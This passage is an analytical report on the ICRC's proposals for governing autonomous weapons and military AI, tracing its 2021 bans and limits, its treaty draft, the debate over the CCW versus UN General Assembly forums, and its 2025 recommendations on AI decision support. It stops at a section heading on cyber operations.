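# The ICRC's position on where military AI and autonomous weapons should be governed

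## The ICRC, the laws of war and the 2021 position on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that helps people in armed conflict and promotes the laws of war. Those laws, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), limit how armed forces may fight and protect people who are not fighting or have stopped fighting. Since May 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt a new treaty on autonomous weapons that would ban two kinds and restrict all the others. It repeated the request in 2023 in a joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General.

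The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. Sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, software compares the reading with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular target and may not know when or where the strike will come. In its position paper of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) described these weapons more plainly as "weapons that fire themselves when triggered by an object or person".

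The definition is deliberately broad. It does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers a landmine and a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. It excludes a drone whose operator picks each target by remote control, no matter how much software helps fly it.

### An adviser without a vote

The ICRC is formally a private Swiss association. Its *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2017) provide for 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, whom the existing members choose. But states have given it tasks that no ordinary charity has. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every state, formally recognise it. The statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (1986) were adopted by a conference where governments sit alongside Red Cross bodies. They charge the ICRC with working for the "faithful application" of IHL and with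 preparing "any development thereof", and this second task gives it the authority to propose a treaty.

States make treaties, and the ICRC is not a state, so it cannot vote for one. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech that launched the ICRC's 2021 position, its president at the time, Peter Maurer, told diplomats that it was "for States to decide" whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them.

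The ICRC's influence comes from its record. States adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on the ICRC's initiative, according to its *Our mandate and mission*. According to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, expert meetings in the 1970s formed the basis of the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, said in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* that the ICRC's stance had greatly affected the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

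The ICRC has had less success with nuclear weapons. In *Weapons* (2015), a statement to the UN, it repeated its call for a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed states have kept them. ICRC support seems to help weapons treaties, but it does not persuade military powers to join when they want to keep the weapon.

### The rules that any weapon must meet

The ICRC bases most of its argument on four parts of IHL. Its 2026 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains how each one works.

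The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A radar or a warship qualifies by nature, and a hotel qualifies by use only while troops sleep in it. A person's status can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight (*hors de combat*).

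The principle of distinction implies a ban on indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. IHL also prohibits altogether weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could use them any other way.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must make this judgement beforehand, from what is reasonably foreseeable, and there is no formula for it.

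Under the rule of precautions in attack, commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm looks excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

Legal review takes place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances of use. Each state reviews its own weapons. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) noted that few states carry out such reviews and that no standard methods exist for testing autonomous weapons.

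All of these rules place obligations on people, which makes them difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. A soldier with a rifle judges the target when pulling the trigger. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement when activating it, for every strike it might carry out over the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC argues that nobody can do this unless the possible outcomes are few, and most of the measures it asks for are meant to limit them.

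### Where states discuss this

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2016 through a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which meets in New York, deals with disarmament. It passes resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block one, but resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would.

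The General Assembly process on military AI began with resolution 79/239 in 2024 and continued with resolution 80/58 in 2025. It covers weapons and other military uses of AI, including decision-support systems, which are software that gives military staff analyses and recommendations.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's general forum on AI, first met in Geneva in July 2026. By then states had been discussing autonomous weapons for twelve years.

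### From "limits" to "law", 2015 to 2021

The ICRC came to its 2021 position slowly. In April 2015, it told states at a CCW meeting of experts that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium" (*Autonomous weapon systems*, 2015). It asked them to consider whether, and under what circumstances, a machine could acceptably make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Six months later, in the First Committee, it encouraged states to start setting limits on autonomy in the "critical functions" of weapons, meaning selecting and attacking targets.

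In 2016 the ICRC described three routes states could take: strengthening their national legal reviews, defining the problematic weapons and limiting those, or working out how much human control law and ethics require. It preferred the third, alongside better reviews. It also listed factors that make a weapon's effects more or less foreseeable, including its type of target, its surroundings, how far it moves, how long it runs and whether a person can switch it off. A fixed missile-defence gun with one task is fairly predictable, but a mobile weapon that searches for targets over a wide area, or that learns, is much less so. The ICRC's 2021 limits are recognisably based on these factors.

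The legal form of any limits was still undecided. In 2019 the CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed to work towards recommendations on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that did not commit them to a treaty. The ICRC had never said whether the limits it proposed should be law, policy standards or shared practice.

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC decided in favour of new legally binding rules. It reasoned that existing IHL does not answer every question these weapons raise and that binding rules would bring legal certainty and stability. It feared that without them military practice would weaken people's existing protections. It also named political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria as useful complements. In *Autonomous weapons*, a later statement to the expert group, it doubted that such commitments would be precise enough on their own to stop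 states developing weapons that others consider illegal. It saw states' continuing disagreement about the role of humans in applying the law as a further reason to negotiate.

### What the ICRC asked for

The position has two bans and four kinds of limit.

One ban the ICRC proposes covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The legal reason is that indiscriminate weapons are already prohibited. If commanders cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot aim the weapon at a military objective or limit its effects. A legal reviewer cannot assess it either, and nobody can later explain why it struck a particular person, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The humanitarian reasons are the danger to civilians and soldiers and the risk that an unforeseen strike escalates a conflict. The ICRC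 gives no separate ethical argument for this ban, but its general objection to leaving life and death to sensors and software applies to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, including unpredictable ones.

The other ban is on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people directly. The main argument for it is ethical. It holds that a machine has no moral agency, so when its processing determines who dies, nobody has made a morally responsible decision about that person or recognised their dignity. There is also a practical argument that a weapon that fires on a profile leaves no room for the restraint a soldier may show by holding fire even when shooting would be lawful.

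The legal argument is that a target profile cannot define who is protected. People surrender in many ways, and states disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among those that read it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that read it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one picking it up. The humanitarian consequence is that civilians and wounded soldiers may trigger a strike themselves.

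Proponents reply that machines might do better than frightened, tired humans. The ICRC thinks the right comparison is between people who use weapons against targets they choose and people who use them against targets they do not specifically choose. It holds that the second practice makes every existing difficulty worse. This is a good point about who bears the legal duty, but the paper offers no data to support it as a prediction of how many civilians would be killed.

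The ICRC also wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody was using anti-personnel autonomous weapons other than mines. Within days, *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, pointed to a possible exception. It quoted a UN panel's report that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down" convoys and retreating forces during fighting in Libya in March 2020. The quoted passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected a person as a target by itself, but it casts some doubt on the ICRC's account of existing restraint.

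For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposed a combination of limits:

- **Targets.** States could confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, warships or incoming missiles. Their legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, whereas a civilian truck that carries soldiers in the morning may carry refugees by noon.
- **Duration, area and scale.** A short operation over a small area with few strikes lets the user foresee what the weapon will meet and judge a specific attack.
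- **Situations of use.** States could allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Maurer gave the example of a sensor that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and strikes every bus over a wide area.
- **Human supervision.** Somebody must be able to watch the weapon and to intervene and deactivate it in time, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack means little if nobody can.

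Each limit makes it easier to follow the rules on attacks, lowers the risk to civilians, and addresses the ethical concern by leaving more of the decision to a person. Armed forces already work roughly this way. In 2021, most autonomous weapons ran for short periods, away from civilians, and under an operator's supervision.

The ICRC's papers do not fully resolve two difficulties. Maurer named tanks among the acceptable targets, but tanks have crews. If the objection is that a machine should not reduce a human life to sensor data, it is not obvious why it does not also apply to the crew. The ICRC acknowledges that the ethical concern extends to weapons that endanger people incidentally, but it draws the line for a ban at targeting people directly, which is easier to write into a treaty.

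Supervision is awkward in another way. Militaries want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote-controlled weapon, and a jammed link also defeats supervision. Speed raises the same problem. Defense One quoted General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, who doubted that any human could keep up with a drone swarm. (The ICRC's later legal paper would accept a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where supervision is not feasible.)

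### The landmine comparison

Some states told the ICRC that there was too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new rules. The ICRC replied that mines have provided that evidence for decades. A mine is a "victim-activated weapon" that explodes when something touches it or comes near, so the person who laid it doesn't choose the time or the victim. The ICRC holds that newer autonomous weapons work by the same basic process.

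In 1980 states adopted a CCW protocol that restricted the use of mines. It proved too weak, so in 1996 they amended it to add requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. In 1997 a large majority of states went further and banned mines that a person sets off, while anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. The ICRC's 2021 position draws a similar line, and would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict those that target objects.

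The comparison with mines has limits. Much of the horror of mines comes from their staying in the ground for years after a war, whereas a drone may fly for only half an hour. A modern sensor can also distinguish more things than a pressure plate can. But these differences mostly affect how long and how accurately the weapon works, while the ICRC's objection is about who chooses the victim. The ICRC also notes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. It therefore prefers the precedent of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995, before any army had fielded them.

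### One munition, two uses

In a hypothetical example, a commander sends out a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The drone is sent for 30 minutes over 25 square kilometres of empty desert. Its target profile is the signal of one type of enemy air-defence radar. An operator watches the feed and can abort the attack.

Neither ban applies, because the target is an object and the commander can say exactly what will trigger a strike. The munition also stays within the four limits, since a radar is military by nature, the time is short and the area small, no civilians are present, and a person can intervene. The commander must still respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and can do so in these conditions.

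Now someone loads new software into the same airframe and sends it over a town. The target profile is "fighters", which in practice means adults who carry something long and move in groups. The ban on anti-personnel weapons applies even if the software is right 99 times in 100. If the software learned its profile from thousands of images and the commander cannot tell what it will match, the ban on unpredictable weapons applies as well. The four limits don't apply, because they govern only weapons that neither ban covers.

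Existing law would probably prohibit the flight over the town too. The munition might strike a plumber carrying a length of pipe, or a fighter who has just put up his hands, and the commander could not have ruled that out at launch. A proper legal review of the new software should have prevented the flight. But without a treaty to settle the question in advance, lawyers would have to argue it for each weapon and each attack, and each state's lawyers could reach a different answer.

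In the intermediate cases, only one limit rules out the munition. If it keeps its radar profile but flies over the town, the limit on situations of use rules it out. If it targets pickup trucks in the desert, the limit on targets does, because a pickup is a military target only while fighters use it. The 2021 text introduces these limits as suggestions, with the words "such as", so states could have combined them more loosely than this example assumes.

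### How experts received it

Early reactions were warm. Defense One quoted Sauer calling the announcement "potentially game-changing" for the UN talks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to be guided by the ICRC. He placed its approach between the campaigners who sought a total ban and the US government, which pressed for compliance with existing law. Article 36 most valued the proposal's structure, which banned some weapons and regulated the rest. It thought this gave a common basis for debate to people who had talked past each other for years. The group noted that an ethics committee of the French defence ministry had also divided these weapons into those that are unacceptable and those that need regulation, though the committee might draw the line elsewhere.

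In *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, Davison and Sverre later reported significant support among many states. They worked for the ICRC and the Norwegian Red Cross, so they were not neutral observers. The ICRC itself had acknowledged that some states thought national measures were enough.

Scharre also said that if the recommendations gained traction, the debate would turn to the meaning of the terms, beginning with what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". This is a serious concern because the ICRC acknowledges in its own paper that some unpredictability is inherent in every autonomous weapon. The ban therefore depends on what counts as "sufficiently" predictable, and the ICRC's position sets no threshold for that.

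The ICRC wrote that machine learning techniques make it "extremely difficult" for humans to understand how a weapon functions, so how many of these weapons the ban would cover depends heavily on how strictly it is read. A strict reading would cover nearly any weapon that relies on machine learning to find its targets, while a loose one might cover only weapons whose targeting changes after launch and let a state keep almost everything it was developing. The later legal paper calls for users to be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and lists machine learning as a likely source of unpredictable effects. This points towards the strict reading but does not settle the matter. In 2021 the ICRC said only that it looked forward to working out with states exactly what the bans would cover.

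## The appeal with the UN Secretary-General and the choice of forum, 2021 to May 2025

The ICRC took its position to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. At a review conference, the parties review the treaty and can decide to negotiate a new protocol. In its *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021), the ICRC urged the parties to set out a path to binding rules, "such as through a decision to negotiate a new CCW Protocol". Maurer (2021), in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, a recorded address to the delegates, asked for a decision to start negotiating "a new instrument".

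The parties agreed only to ten more days of expert talks in 2022. The mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and did not mention negotiating a treaty.

Accounts of who was responsible differ a little. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the campaign for a ban, named Russia, the United States, India and Israel. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, started earlier in the year, when the expert group failed to agree on a report. Russia, India and Cuba had objected to most of the draft, so the chair issued it as a personal summary and the conference had little to build on. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States would work on a voluntary "code of conduct"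 but not on a treaty, while Russia resisted almost any substantive text.

Sixteen states, including Germany and South Africa, complained in a joint statement that a party had abused the consensus rule. They meant Russia but did not name it. Brazil, Chile and Mexico went further and said they would consider a route outside the CCW (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

### Support grows elsewhere

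The next expert session opened in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Delegates spent the first two of its five days arguing over whether and how to meet. At the July session they cut most of the substance from the chair's draft and recommended that discussions "intensify" in 2023. The ICRC replied that these conclusions did not reflect the seriousness of the issue. It called for steps towards treaty negotiations "at the international level", this time without giving a CCW protocol as an example.

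In October 2022 Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not Russia, China, India or Israel. They supported prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulating the rest, and wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits". They did not ask for a treaty, and they praised the CCW's work. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* treated the politics around the statement as more important than its wording. That seems right, since the United States had now joined a collective statement in a forum where Russia had no veto.

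Latin American and Caribbean states went further in February 2023, when more than 30 of them met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which committed them to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (2023), Spoljaric Egger, Maurer's successor as ICRC president, had urged them to make such a commitment and regretted the lack of progress after nine years of discussions in Geneva. According to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, the communiqué left the forum open, mentioning both the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) welcomed the communiqué for making political work outside the CCW normal and for involving Caribbean states that the CCW does not include.

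These governments were still pursuing a protocol through the CCW in Geneva. Argentina, Costa Rica and eleven others had proposed a draft Protocol VI in July 2022 and submitted a revised version in May 2023.

That May, the expert group agreed that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot be used in line with IHL. The ICRC objected that this added nothing to existing law. The conclusion covers only use, so a state could still develop such a weapon, and it gives no guidance on which weapons cannot be used lawfully. Most delegations supported a requirement in the chair's draft that weapons be predictable and explainable, but the final text omitted it.

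### The joint appeal of October 2023

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called on world leaders to launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* broadly follows the ICRC's 2021 scheme of bans and limits. Human Rights Watch noted that Guterres had already set the 2026 deadline that July in a policy paper, the New Agenda for Peace.

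Guterres and Spoljaric accepted that IHL already covers autonomous weapons, since it prohibits some weapons and restricts the use of all others. They wanted a treaty because, without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply".

Opponents of a new treaty cite the same disagreement as a reason against negotiating one. Australia wanted states to build a shared understanding of existing law before they pursued a new instrument, and Canada said it was unclear which gaps a treaty would fill. The ICRC answers that states would reach a shared understanding by negotiating a treaty. Its case is stronger because a decade of discussion without negotiation had not settled the matter, though a vaguely worded treaty would not settle it either.

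The appeal also took a harder line on machine learning. In May the ICRC had written that the ban on unpredictable weapons would "perhaps" cover all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. In October the two leaders called such control "an unacceptably dangerous proposition" because the software was "fundamentally unpredictable" and "writes itself". This description is too sweeping. Developers can freeze a trained model before deployment so that it no longer changes, although its response to an unfamiliar scene may still be hard to predict.

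Guterres and Spoljaric named no forum. They listed the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly as places where states had laid the groundwork, and asked them to build on it. (They would appeal together again in August 2026.)

### Treaty language for a treaty without a home

Four weeks later the First Committee took up a draft resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors. Russia objected that the text was an attempt to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to a meeting report by the United Nations (2023). On 22 December the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against, and the United States and Japan voted in favour, as Arab News Japan's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reported. In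 the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, but did not start negotiations.

The ICRC responded to the request for views with its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated 19 March 2024, which sets out wording for most of a treaty's main provisions. The submission keeps the substance of the ICRC's 2021 definition of an autonomous weapon, but adds that human input counts as intervention only if it materially affects the choice of target or the strike. A state therefore could not avoid the treaty by having an operator press a button as a formality.

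Both bans would cover developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring the weapons as well as using them. For unpredictable weapons, the ICRC turned the principle into a two-part test, and a weapon that failed either part would be illegal. First, the user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, including what will trigger it. Second, the user must be able to predict and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires. A commander who knows that a munition will strike anything with a certain heat signature, but does not know how many such objects are in the area, may pass the first part and fail the second.

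The ban on anti-personnel weapons would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the 1997 mine ban treaty.

The limits on other weapons became firmer in some respects. In 2021 the ICRC offered them as examples, but the 2024 text says that states "shall" take measures, which should include every item on the list. A weapon that nobody can switch off in time would need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up that deactivates the weapon.

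In 2021 the ICRC suggested that states confine autonomous weapons to situations with no civilians present. The 2024 draft replaces this with a weaker limit on the place, time and situation of use, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". The 2021 version would probably have ruled out using a drone to hunt radars near a few scattered farms, but the 2024 draft might allow it. The ICRC pointed out that similar language already appears in Additional Protocol I and two CCW protocols. States may find familiar wording easier to accept.

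The ICRC also wrote that work on verification should not delay the rules, noting that the CCW protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification provisions. Compliance would still be hard to verify in practice. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but counting drones would not show whether they are legal, because that may depend on their software.

The submission repeats the joint appeal's list of forums and again does not choose one. The draft would suit several forums, since states could adopt it as a CCW protocol or as a separate treaty with some changes to the final clauses. Its proposed preamble mirrors the CCW's, and its provisions borrow from CCW protocols and from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

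### To New York, May 2025

Guterres published the report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024), in July 2024. He repeated the 2026 deadline and supported work in both the CCW and the General Assembly. He asked the CCW's parties to fulfil the expert group's mandate as soon as possible, invited other states to join or observe, and encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the matter.

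The Assembly responded on 2 December 2024 with resolution 79/62, also titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those that abstained.

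States agreed to hold informal consultations in New York in 2025, but not to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributed this limit to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. The sponsors also took care not to compete with the expert group in Geneva. Under the resolution, as quoted on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the consultations were to proceed "in full complementarity with" the group and help it fulfil its mandate.

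Ninety-six states attended on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The chair of the expert group briefed them on its work and invited those outside the CCW to observe or join. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) told them that the group's working draft (the "rolling text") was "taking shape as a sound basis for negotiations". She also asked about police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Police use is a reason to involve the General Assembly, because it is hard to address in the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. But for the next step, she asked states to consider how to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings".

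### Who must be in the room

Supporters of the CCW argue that rules on autonomous weapons are of little use unless they bind the states that build them. Those states already take part in the expert group, along with military and technical specialists, and the convention was designed so that new protocols could be added. Several governments also warned Guterres that parallel talks could fragment the work.

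Critics reply that including these states in the talks has not produced a treaty. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, two Human Rights Watch specialists proposed a stand-alone process or one that begins in the General Assembly. They wrote that like-minded states had used votes to negotiate strong treaties in 15 months or less. In a comment on resolution 79/62, Stop Killer Robots called for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

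The best precedent for using the CCW is Protocol IV of 1995, which bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The parties adopted it by consensus, and the ICRC considers the ban binding on all states as customary law. But armed forces gave up little by accepting it, because they had not yet fielded the weapon. They could also keep lasers for aiming and for damaging equipment, provided they took feasible precautions against blinding anyone.

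Anti-vehicle mines were harder to regulate because armies had them and wanted to keep them. Between 2003 and 2006, CCW parties tried and failed to agree on a protocol. Twenty-five states, including the United States, promised national measures instead. In 2018 anti-vehicle mines caused 569 recorded casualties, more than half of them civilians.

States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated their own treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008 respectively. Both are much stronger than anything states had agreed by consensus, and more than 160 states joined the mine treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. The bans influenced some states that had not joined, and the trade in anti-personnel mines largely ended. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours moved to leave the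 mine treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which began in the General Assembly, has no nuclear-armed members.

Consensus can also protect a strong treaty. After the cluster munitions ban, some CCW parties sought a protocol with weaker standards, and supporters of the ban stopped it. In Costa Rica, Spoljaric thanked Latin American and Caribbean states for their part in this.

Autonomous weapons resemble anti-vehicle mines more than blinding lasers because the major powers are already investing in them, so a strong CCW protocol is unlikely unless those powers change their minds. A separate treaty could be stronger, but it would probably begin without the leading developers. Their absence would matter more than it did for anti-personnel mines, which many countries could make cheaply. The treaty could still stop its members from buying or hosting autonomous weapons, and it might put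 pressure on other countries.

The potential of majority voting is still untested because its supporters have not fully used it. In 2024 they had 166 votes but settled for consultations to avoid a break with the United States. Moving negotiations out of the CCW removes the formal veto, but a state whose participation everyone wants keeps much of its influence.

Governments' submissions to the UN Secretary-General show substantial support for the CCW as a forum, but no majority for or against it. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) examined 58 submissions from states and groups of states. In 27 of them, governments considered the CCW the preferable or an appropriate forum, and the other 31 did not necessarily reject it. Governments supported a binding instrument in 35 submissions, so at least four submissions must have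 supported both. Chile and Bulgaria, for instance, wanted a binding protocol inside the CCW. Australia opposed a treaty for now and also opposed a parallel process, while Brazil supported the expert group but wanted states to explore every avenue.

### "In whichever forum they choose"

In an April 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC said it backs a binding treaty negotiated by states "in whichever forum they choose". Its history partly explains this position, since it has promoted bans both through the CCW, as with blinding lasers, and outside it, as with mines and cluster munitions. It also has to work with governments on every side of a war, and campaigning to bypass the CCW would have put it in open conflict with Russia and other states that defend the consensus rule.

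The neutral stance lets the ICRC advise the expert group and the General Assembly at the same time, and wording it drafts for one can be used in the other. It also means that states cannot dismiss the ICRC's arguments about the weapons as a procedural manoeuvre.

The appeal sets a deadline for a treaty but does not name a forum for negotiating it. A government can therefore endorse a treaty by 2026 and still oppose every meeting that might negotiate one, without contradicting anything the ICRC has asked for on forum. Leaving the forum open is also not entirely neutral in practice. In late 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. As of May 2025 no other UN body had a comparable drafting task, so unless states decided otherwise, any negotiations to meet the ICRC's deadline would take place in the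 CCW, where any one state could block the result.

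## Military AI beyond weapons and its relation to general AI governance, 2025 to 2026

Armed forces use AI for much more than autonomous weapons. They use it to sort intelligence, suggest targets, advise on whom to detain and help break into enemy computers, often with a person making the final decision. The UN General Assembly had no process for such uses until the end of 2024.

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (resolution 79/239). The resolution affirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to military AI from design to decommissioning. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments, the ICRC, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and to report on them with a catalogue of proposed rules. The resolution excludes civilian AI. It also asked for a "specific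 focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", because the CCW's expert group was already working on those.

### The ICRC's submission of April 2025

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (11 April 2025) starts from existing law. IHL does not mention AI, but it already prohibits indiscriminate, chemical and biological weapons, whether or not AI runs them. A commander also cannot leave it to software to judge whether an attack is lawful.

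Where existing law falls short, the ICRC would accept a new treaty, operational guidance or a policy, depending on the use. It asked states to discuss particular applications, starting with those that endanger people most. This request is much looser than its call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The flexibility makes sense because "military AI" includes both programs that order spare parts and programs that recommend whom to kill, and a single rule would suit neither. But it also allows any government to say that its own tools need only guidance.

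The ICRC singled out three uses of AI as especially risky, beginning with autonomous weapons. It repeated its concern about machine learning and warned that swarms may behave in ways nobody can predict from the individual drones. It also warned that a software update or a change in military doctrine could turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one.

In 2025, the ICRC repeated its proposed bans and limits on autonomous weapons, but one limit was unexpectedly stricter than in the 2024 treaty draft. The draft had asked states only to avoid concentrations of civilians, while the 2025 list again allows these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC still referred states to the 2024 draft for detailed wording, so it is unclear which version it prefers.

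### When the officer still decides

Decision-support systems draw on sources such as satellite images, phone signals and social media posts, but leave the decision to an officer. The ICRC worries that the officer's decision can become a formality.

Part of the problem is that reliable data is scarce in a war zone, and enemies plant false signals. Even good training data becomes outdated, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other. For instance, a model might learn that vehicles moving at night without lights usually belong to fighters. Once air strikes begin, families may also flee at night without lights, and the model will keep flagging them as fighters until someone retrains it.

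Errors can also compound when several systems feed one decision. Suppose one program matches a phone to its owner, a second infers from the owner's contacts that this person is a fighter, and a third identifies the building the person is in. If each is right 95 times in 100 and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), but the officer making the decision may see just a name and an address.

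Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and it is stronger under stress. The ICRC fears that an officer who launches an attack based only on the software's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". IHL requires the officer to weigh all the information reasonably available, and one who merely confirms the output has not done so, even if the target happens to be lawful.

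The ICRC accepts that software can gather information about where civilians are and help planners choose the weapon and method of attack likely to harm the fewest of them. It does not want armies to give up such tools. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before a strike. The ICRC would also like developers to build tools for protection, such as software that tracks the movement of civilians or recognises the red cross emblem and alerts troops.

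In a later question-and-answer page on military AI, the ICRC added that such a tool cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and would only repeat the policy's effects faster and on a larger scale.

The ICRC gives no figures for the harm or benefit of AI decision support. It bases its case on what is known about machine learning, wartime data and how people behave under pressure. That is enough to justify careful testing and training but not a general ban on decision support, which the ICRC does not ask for.

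### What the annex asks of armies and developers

The submission ends with 16 "preliminary" recommendations on decision support. Most describe what armies and developers "should" do, but the ICRC wrote "must" in several places.

The ICRC holds that states must include a decision-support system in their legal reviews if it forms part of a weapon or of the process for using one. It reasons that the duty to review covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and that software that shapes how an army uses its weapons is part of the method. Reviewers must consider how people will behave when using the system, including automation bias. For other tools that inform decisions to use force or detain someone, the ICRC recommends a review, at least as good practice. These reviews would demand a lot of states, few of which review even their weapons.

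Developers should retest a system whenever its purpose changes, a modification alters how it works, or it performs badly in the field. They should record what the tests could not cover, for example if they tested the system only in simulations.

The ICRC completely rules out using AI decision support in the command and control of nuclear weapons, or to produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Without the second prohibition, an army could describe the software that selects the people to attack as mere "support" and the weapon as carrying out its advice.

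The ICRC wants detaining authorities to keep direct contact with detainees, because guards who only watch a screen miss problems they would notice in person. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing parts of planning to give people time to think. Armies may resist this recommendation more than any other in the annex, since speed is one of the main reasons they buy these systems.

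### Cyber and information operations

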